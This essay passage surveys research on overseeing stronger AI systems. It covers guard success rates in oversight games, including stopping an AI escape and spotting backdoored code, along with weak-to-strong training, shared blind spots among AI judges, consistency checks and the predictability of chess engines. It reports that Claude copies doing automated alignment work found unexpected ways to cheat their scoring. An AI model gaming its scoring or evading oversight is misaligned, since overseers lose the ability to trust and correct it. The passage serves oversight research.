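| Game | The guard's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | judge which debater is right | 51.7% |
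| Mafia | find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot harmful code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These chances fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. But the gap matters less for tasks that the guard can already do perfectly. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent. Proof checking is similar, since a simple program can do it without mistakes.

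The games are only a rough guide to real oversight. The hidden code was often obvious to people, and smarter models were better at making it work but not at disguising it. The debate figure assumes that the two debaters do not cooperate to deceive the judge. A rating gap also does not show whether the stronger model has different ideas or just makes fewer mistakes.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

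In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, mistakes included. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the idea in 2023. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, they trained a model of about GPT-4's level on the answers of one at GPT-2's level, and the student became much better than its supervisor. The usual measure is

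performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. A result of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that the supervisor's mistakes cost it nothing.

A student can outdo its supervisor because it already knows a lot. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains that the weak answers draw out features that the strong model learned earlier. The student can also learn something new from its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked at test questions that the weak supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct answers. Strong models trained on the weak supervisor's answers instead got 42% of these questions right.

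In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on the four most promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a stronger student. Copies of Claude then worked for five more days, about 800 hours in total, and recovered 97% at a cost of around $18,000. But the student had only about four billion parameters and the supervisor half a billion. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model.

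Claude could improve its methods because a server scored each attempt against known answers. Anthropic says the copies of Claude still found unexpected ways to cheat. Nobody could calculate the score for a task that no person can do, because measuring both the ceiling and the student's accuracy requires the right answers. Weak supervision is also least reliable on unfamiliar material, where confidently wrong answers can derail the training, according to *Trust Functions* (2026).

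### When reviewers share a blind spot

An AI reviewer may overlook the same faults as the AI it checks. Suppose two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The chance that both accept a particular false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their mistakes are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 8.8%, more than twice as many.

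Using models from different developers, an obvious remedy, did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 open models. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

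Large panels have the same weakness. If *n* judges' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, the panel gives about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five.

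A judge of a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that one such judge got confidently wrong, and a panel of three language models chose the same wrong answer in 82 of them. In some of these cases the answer key itself may be wrong, which would produce the same agreement.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after correcting for accuracy, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If this trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as people rely on them more.

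### Evaluation without reference answers

Experts with enough time can produce reference answers for checking an AI that is only faster than they are. When no human can solve the problems an AI is given, researchers can still look for contradictions among its answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, which anyone can check without knowing how good the team is.

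Fluri and colleagues tested the chess program Leela, which scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for the equivalent versions differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master's game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, but its estimate fell to zero once Black had played that move. When Leela searched eight times as much, between about a sixth and a third of the failures remained.

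*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores contradictions in a model's forecasts by how much a gambler could earn from them. Suppose a model gives event A a 50% chance, and event B a 50% chance if A happens. It should then give a 25% chance that both happen. If it gives 40% instead, a gambler could combine bets at those odds to make a profit whatever happens.

A model that makes the same mistake every time passes consistency checks. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested two families of frontier models on financial questions and found that 60% of the wrong answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency.

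Gorbett and colleagues illustrate the problem with two claims, that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A consistency check can catch a model that accepts both, because one must be false. But it cannot distinguish a model that accepts only the false claim from one that accepts only the true claim.

Training for consistency makes the check even less useful. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on its own answers, chosen to be consistent with one another. Where the model was far better than people, this worked better than training on human answers. But a model trained this way should contradict itself less often, so its remaining mistakes will be harder to detect by looking for contradictions.

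Judging an AI by outcomes avoids these problems when the outcome is clear. Nobody has to understand a chess engine's moves to see that it wins. But outcomes can take years, and they show only how the AI performs in situations that have come up. KataGo's wins, for example, did not reveal its weakness with rings of stones.

A right answer can also come from a method that won't work elsewhere. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studied AI solutions to hard science problems. Some used bisection, repeatedly halving a range of possible numbers, and skipped the analysis the problem was designed to test. AI auditors from three developers flagged between 26% and 46% of the same 300 solutions as shortcuts of some kind. The auditors tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability, so checking the method as well as the answer doesn't remove the difficulty of overseeing an AI that can solve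 problems the overseer can't.

### Learning the machine's ideas afterwards

A low *q* can rise if people learn. Grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas after studying its moves, and someone who understands an idea can check all later work that uses it. AI can also help people learn. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that people who read an AI verifier's reasons noticed failures they had missed, such as an agent that chose one listing when a cheaper one was still on the screen.

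Explanations can also mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier finding that judges who heard from only one AI adviser became less accurate as the adviser got stronger, because they agreed with it more often. The grandmasters could trust AlphaZero as a teacher because it had already shown its strength in thousands of games, but a player who copied the way KataGo handles rings of stones would have learned a mistake. Learning from a machine is safest when results or proofs have already confirmed that its ideas work, and in those cases supervisors also depend least on understanding the ideas.

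People also need time to understand an AI's new ideas. If a team needs a month for each idea and the AI produces ten a month, the team falls nine further behind every month, and more and more of the work depends on ideas that no person understands. Mathematicians can wait years to understand the Riemann proof because a computer has already checked it. Someone who has to approve an unfamiliar medical treatment this week can't wait, and has no such check to rely on.

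## Which kind of AI is harder to predict?

A supervisor who could predict what an AI will do would need to check its work less. But predicting an AI can mean predicting its next action, its final result or its mistakes, and these are separate skills. For example, a club player watching a chess engine can rarely be sure of its next move but knows it will win, and has no idea which positions it might misjudge.

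### Knowing the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Suppose Kasparov plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess that either player would choose the move that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better is a prediction about how the game will end. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but can predict that they will arrive.

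*Vingean uncertainty*, on the reference site Arbital, argues that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a mind greater than ours. An editor rejected it, saying that nobody could write that story.

A chess player rated 800 points above you has an expected score of 0.99 by the Elo formula, so you can be almost certain of the result. Their moves are much harder to predict. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes Maia, a set of programs that imitate human players at different levels. The version that imitates weak players, rated about 1100, chose the same move as a strong version of Stockfish in 42% of positions. A weak player who guessed that Stockfish would play whatever looked best to them would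 probably be right about that often. If each guess were independent, the chance of getting 40 moves in a row right would be about one in 10¹⁵.

Arbital also describes a player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves in that position. You can predict the next move of both players equally well, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a bad one that came up by chance, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good one that you overlooked. The inference about Deep Blue depends on it being competent in that position. If it isn't, an observer who trusts it will mistake a blunder for a good move.

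None of this depends on why the stronger player is 800 points ahead. The result is equally predictable whether the AI is faster or better in kind.

### When the result is predictable

To predict the result, you have to know the goal. If a friend driving you to the airport secretly wants you to miss your flight, their skill makes you less likely to catch it. A chess engine's goal is known, but the goals of an AI that acts in the wider world may be much less clear. Arbital suggests inferring a goal from what an agent's past actions have in common, though an agent with a different goal might have acted the same way so far.

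Skill also has to decide the outcome, as it does in chess. Skill matters less in forecasting, where chance limits even the best forecasters, and in noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn to force a draw.

Predicting a game-playing program also depends on the program staying within the rules. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) points out that every game is part of a larger world. A program that could get onto the internet might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

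Even when all this holds, you can predict only the part of the result that the goal covers. You can predict that a friend driving you to the airport will get you there, but not whether they'll run red lights on the way. In chess this hardly matters, because the rules forbid every harmful way of winning. A company that tells an AI to raise profits can't rely on such rules, and may care a great deal about how the AI raises them.

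### Would more time help?

If an AI is only faster than people, a person can in principle predict its next step by going through the same reasoning slowly. At 1,000 times human speed, one minute of the AI's thinking would take the person nearly 17 hours, which is far too slow for deciding whether to stop the AI. This method could still be useful beforehand for working out what the AI would do in a few important situations.

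More time does not help someone who lacks the ideas the AI is using. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they don't know the facts that make it work.

But that person lacked centuries of other people's discoveries, and a fast enough mind could make many such discoveries by itself. So slow simulation works only until a fast AI has learned a lot that the person simulating it has not. After that, the person simulating the AI has to catch up on its learning as well as its reasoning.

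An AI can be unpredictable without being smarter than people. Yudkowsky notes that a less capable program can surprise us by searching possibilities that people find hard to think about.

### Slowing an engine down does not make it human

If a chess engine differed from people only in speed, limiting its search should make it play like an ordinary person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this with 15 versions of Stockfish, which looked between one and 15 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. They compared each version's choices with the moves of Lichess players at nine skill levels.

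The Stockfish versions matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. The versions that searched less played worse, but they were no better at predicting weak players. The stronger versions predicted best for players at almost every level, although they played far better chess than the people they were predicting. Earlier, weaker versions of Leela didn't match weak players particularly well either, and the best result for any version was 46%.

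Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but each version was trained on 12 million human games at one skill level. The versions reached 50.8% to 52.9% accuracy in predicting the moves of players close to their own training level. They did this without search; adding it lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The Maia versions for the weakest and strongest players chose the same move 65% of the time, although their ratings were 800 points apart. Stockfish matched no version of Maia on more than about 46% of moves. The strongest Leela matched the strongest Maia on 63%, so an engine that taught itself can still have a lot in common with people.

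Later programs predict people better. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several of them on 884,049 positions from fast games:

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 (a language model) | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Even the best of these is wrong about more than 40% of moves. Players of the same strength often choose different moves, so an AI that was just like a human expert would not be predictable move by move either.

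Human mistakes follow patterns, but the exact mistake is hard to predict. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that programs predict bad chess moves less accurately than good ones because bad moves are more random. Predicting when people will make a mistake is easier. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a chess player's next move would be a blunder, and it was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

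How often chess players blunder also depends on how much time they have left. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes a program that imitates human players and takes their remaining time into account. When people had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves, and the program blundered on 11.4%. When only the timing information was changed, so that the player seemed to have plenty of time, the program's rate on the same boards fell to 9.0%.

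This is roughly what being faster does for a player, because it gives them more thinking time on the same clock. If the program is a fair model of people, about four fifths of the blunders would remain. That suggests a somewhat faster human player would still make many of the mistakes we know to expect, though the experiment doesn't cover a player thousands of times faster.

### Strong engines make poor partners

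An engine that can't predict weaker players also works badly with them. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) had teams of two play chess. A coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it, and the partners could not consult each other. In every team, the weaker partner was the version of Maia that imitates players rated 1100.

The researchers tested three alternatives to Leela as a team's strong partner, and each beat a team that had Leela in that role. The best scored 66.5%, although it scored only 14% against Leela when both played without partners. It needed no extra training because it used models of the other three players to look two moves ahead. Another had practised in games where Maia made some of the moves.

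The best partner's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16. But its Maia lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21. Part of this difference came from traps for the opposing Maia, so predicting weaker players is useful for exploiting them as well as helping them.

All the weak partners were chess programs rather than people. When Hamade and colleagues used models of 23 individual players instead, the best partner's median score fell to 53.3%. They also replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of equal strength, and engines trained to play with either program lost when paired with the other. To work well with a weaker player, an engine has to be adapted to how that player chooses moves as well as to how strong they are.

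*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to reasoning in words. During training, a weaker model takes over at random points, and the stronger model gets its reward only if the two reach the right answer together. On school maths problems, the stronger model learned to avoid jargon and remained accurate. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the models switch at the end of a word rather than a sentence because a strong model could otherwise keep control by never ending its sentence. A weaker model's ability to continue the reasoning suggests, but does not prove, that a person could too.

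### How well do people predict AI?

People can predict a complicated program if it uses an idea they share. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people social media posts that one of 25 hidden algorithms had ranked. After practicing with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

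Participants predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm's idea came readily to mind, was a single concept and was applied as a person would apply it. When any of these conditions failed, they were right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. They could predict a large language model's ratings of writing quality, but did poorly with a simple program that ranked posts by their share of commas. The hard part was finding the idea, since participants who worked out exactly what an algorithm did were right 97.5% of the time.

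An AI can therefore be very different inside and still be predictable, as long as its behaviour fits a familiar concept. The danger is that people will wrongly assume it does. He, Shorrer and Xia (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2025) paid people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in problems about risk, patience and generosity. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict their own choices. They predicted other people much better, and those with more experience of AI did no better than the rest.

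People make similar assumptions about ability. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people's expectations changed after they saw a model answer one question. In one case, seeing a model answer an economics question correctly made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. When mistakes were very serious, GPT-4 matched people's expectations worst of eight models, by a small margin. It answered more questions correctly than the others, but that also made people too confident in it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

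Experts in a subject may be better at predicting where an AI will fail. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments. The models did better on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' own ratings were a poor guide. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chance of success, and that several became more so as they worked through a long task, so supervisors can't simply ask an AI where it will fail.

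### Mistakes where nobody looks

An AI that works like a faster expert should fail where experts fail, so a reviewer knows where to look. Suppose 60% of its faults are in the tenth of the work that experts find hardest. A reviewer who can check only a tenth of the work can find up to 60% of the faults by checking that part. If a different kind of AI makes the same number of faults but spreads them evenly, the same check will find at most 10% of them. If its faults are all in parts that experts find trivial, the check will find none. KataGo had this last kind of weakness, because it mishandled rings of stones that strong human players deal with easily.

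Language models may be less alien than this suggests, because they learn from human writing. Chess offers some support. Maia and Leela use the same kind of network, and Maia plays more like people because it learned from their games. GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than Maia did, although it was a general language model. (It could also see the earlier moves of the game, which Maia in that comparison could not.)

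Language models' mistakes can look human too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday problems about cause and effect, in which changing one word changed the right answer. People and models often failed on the same versions. In 15 of 22 comparisons, one model's answers matched individual people's answers about as well as those people's answers matched each other.

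*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) likewise found that people and reasoning models make similar types of error, though the order of the material affected the models less. But the comparison covers only the 56 tasks on which both people and models made mistakes. It leaves out any task that every person got right and a model got wrong, where a reviewer would not think to look for errors.

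The resemblance may also fade as models improve. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that language models now remember so much more than people that researchers need to weaken them to study how people read. Training by trial and error could make them even less like people, since it rewards whatever works. Leela learned that way, and it predicts human chess moves less accurately than Maia does.
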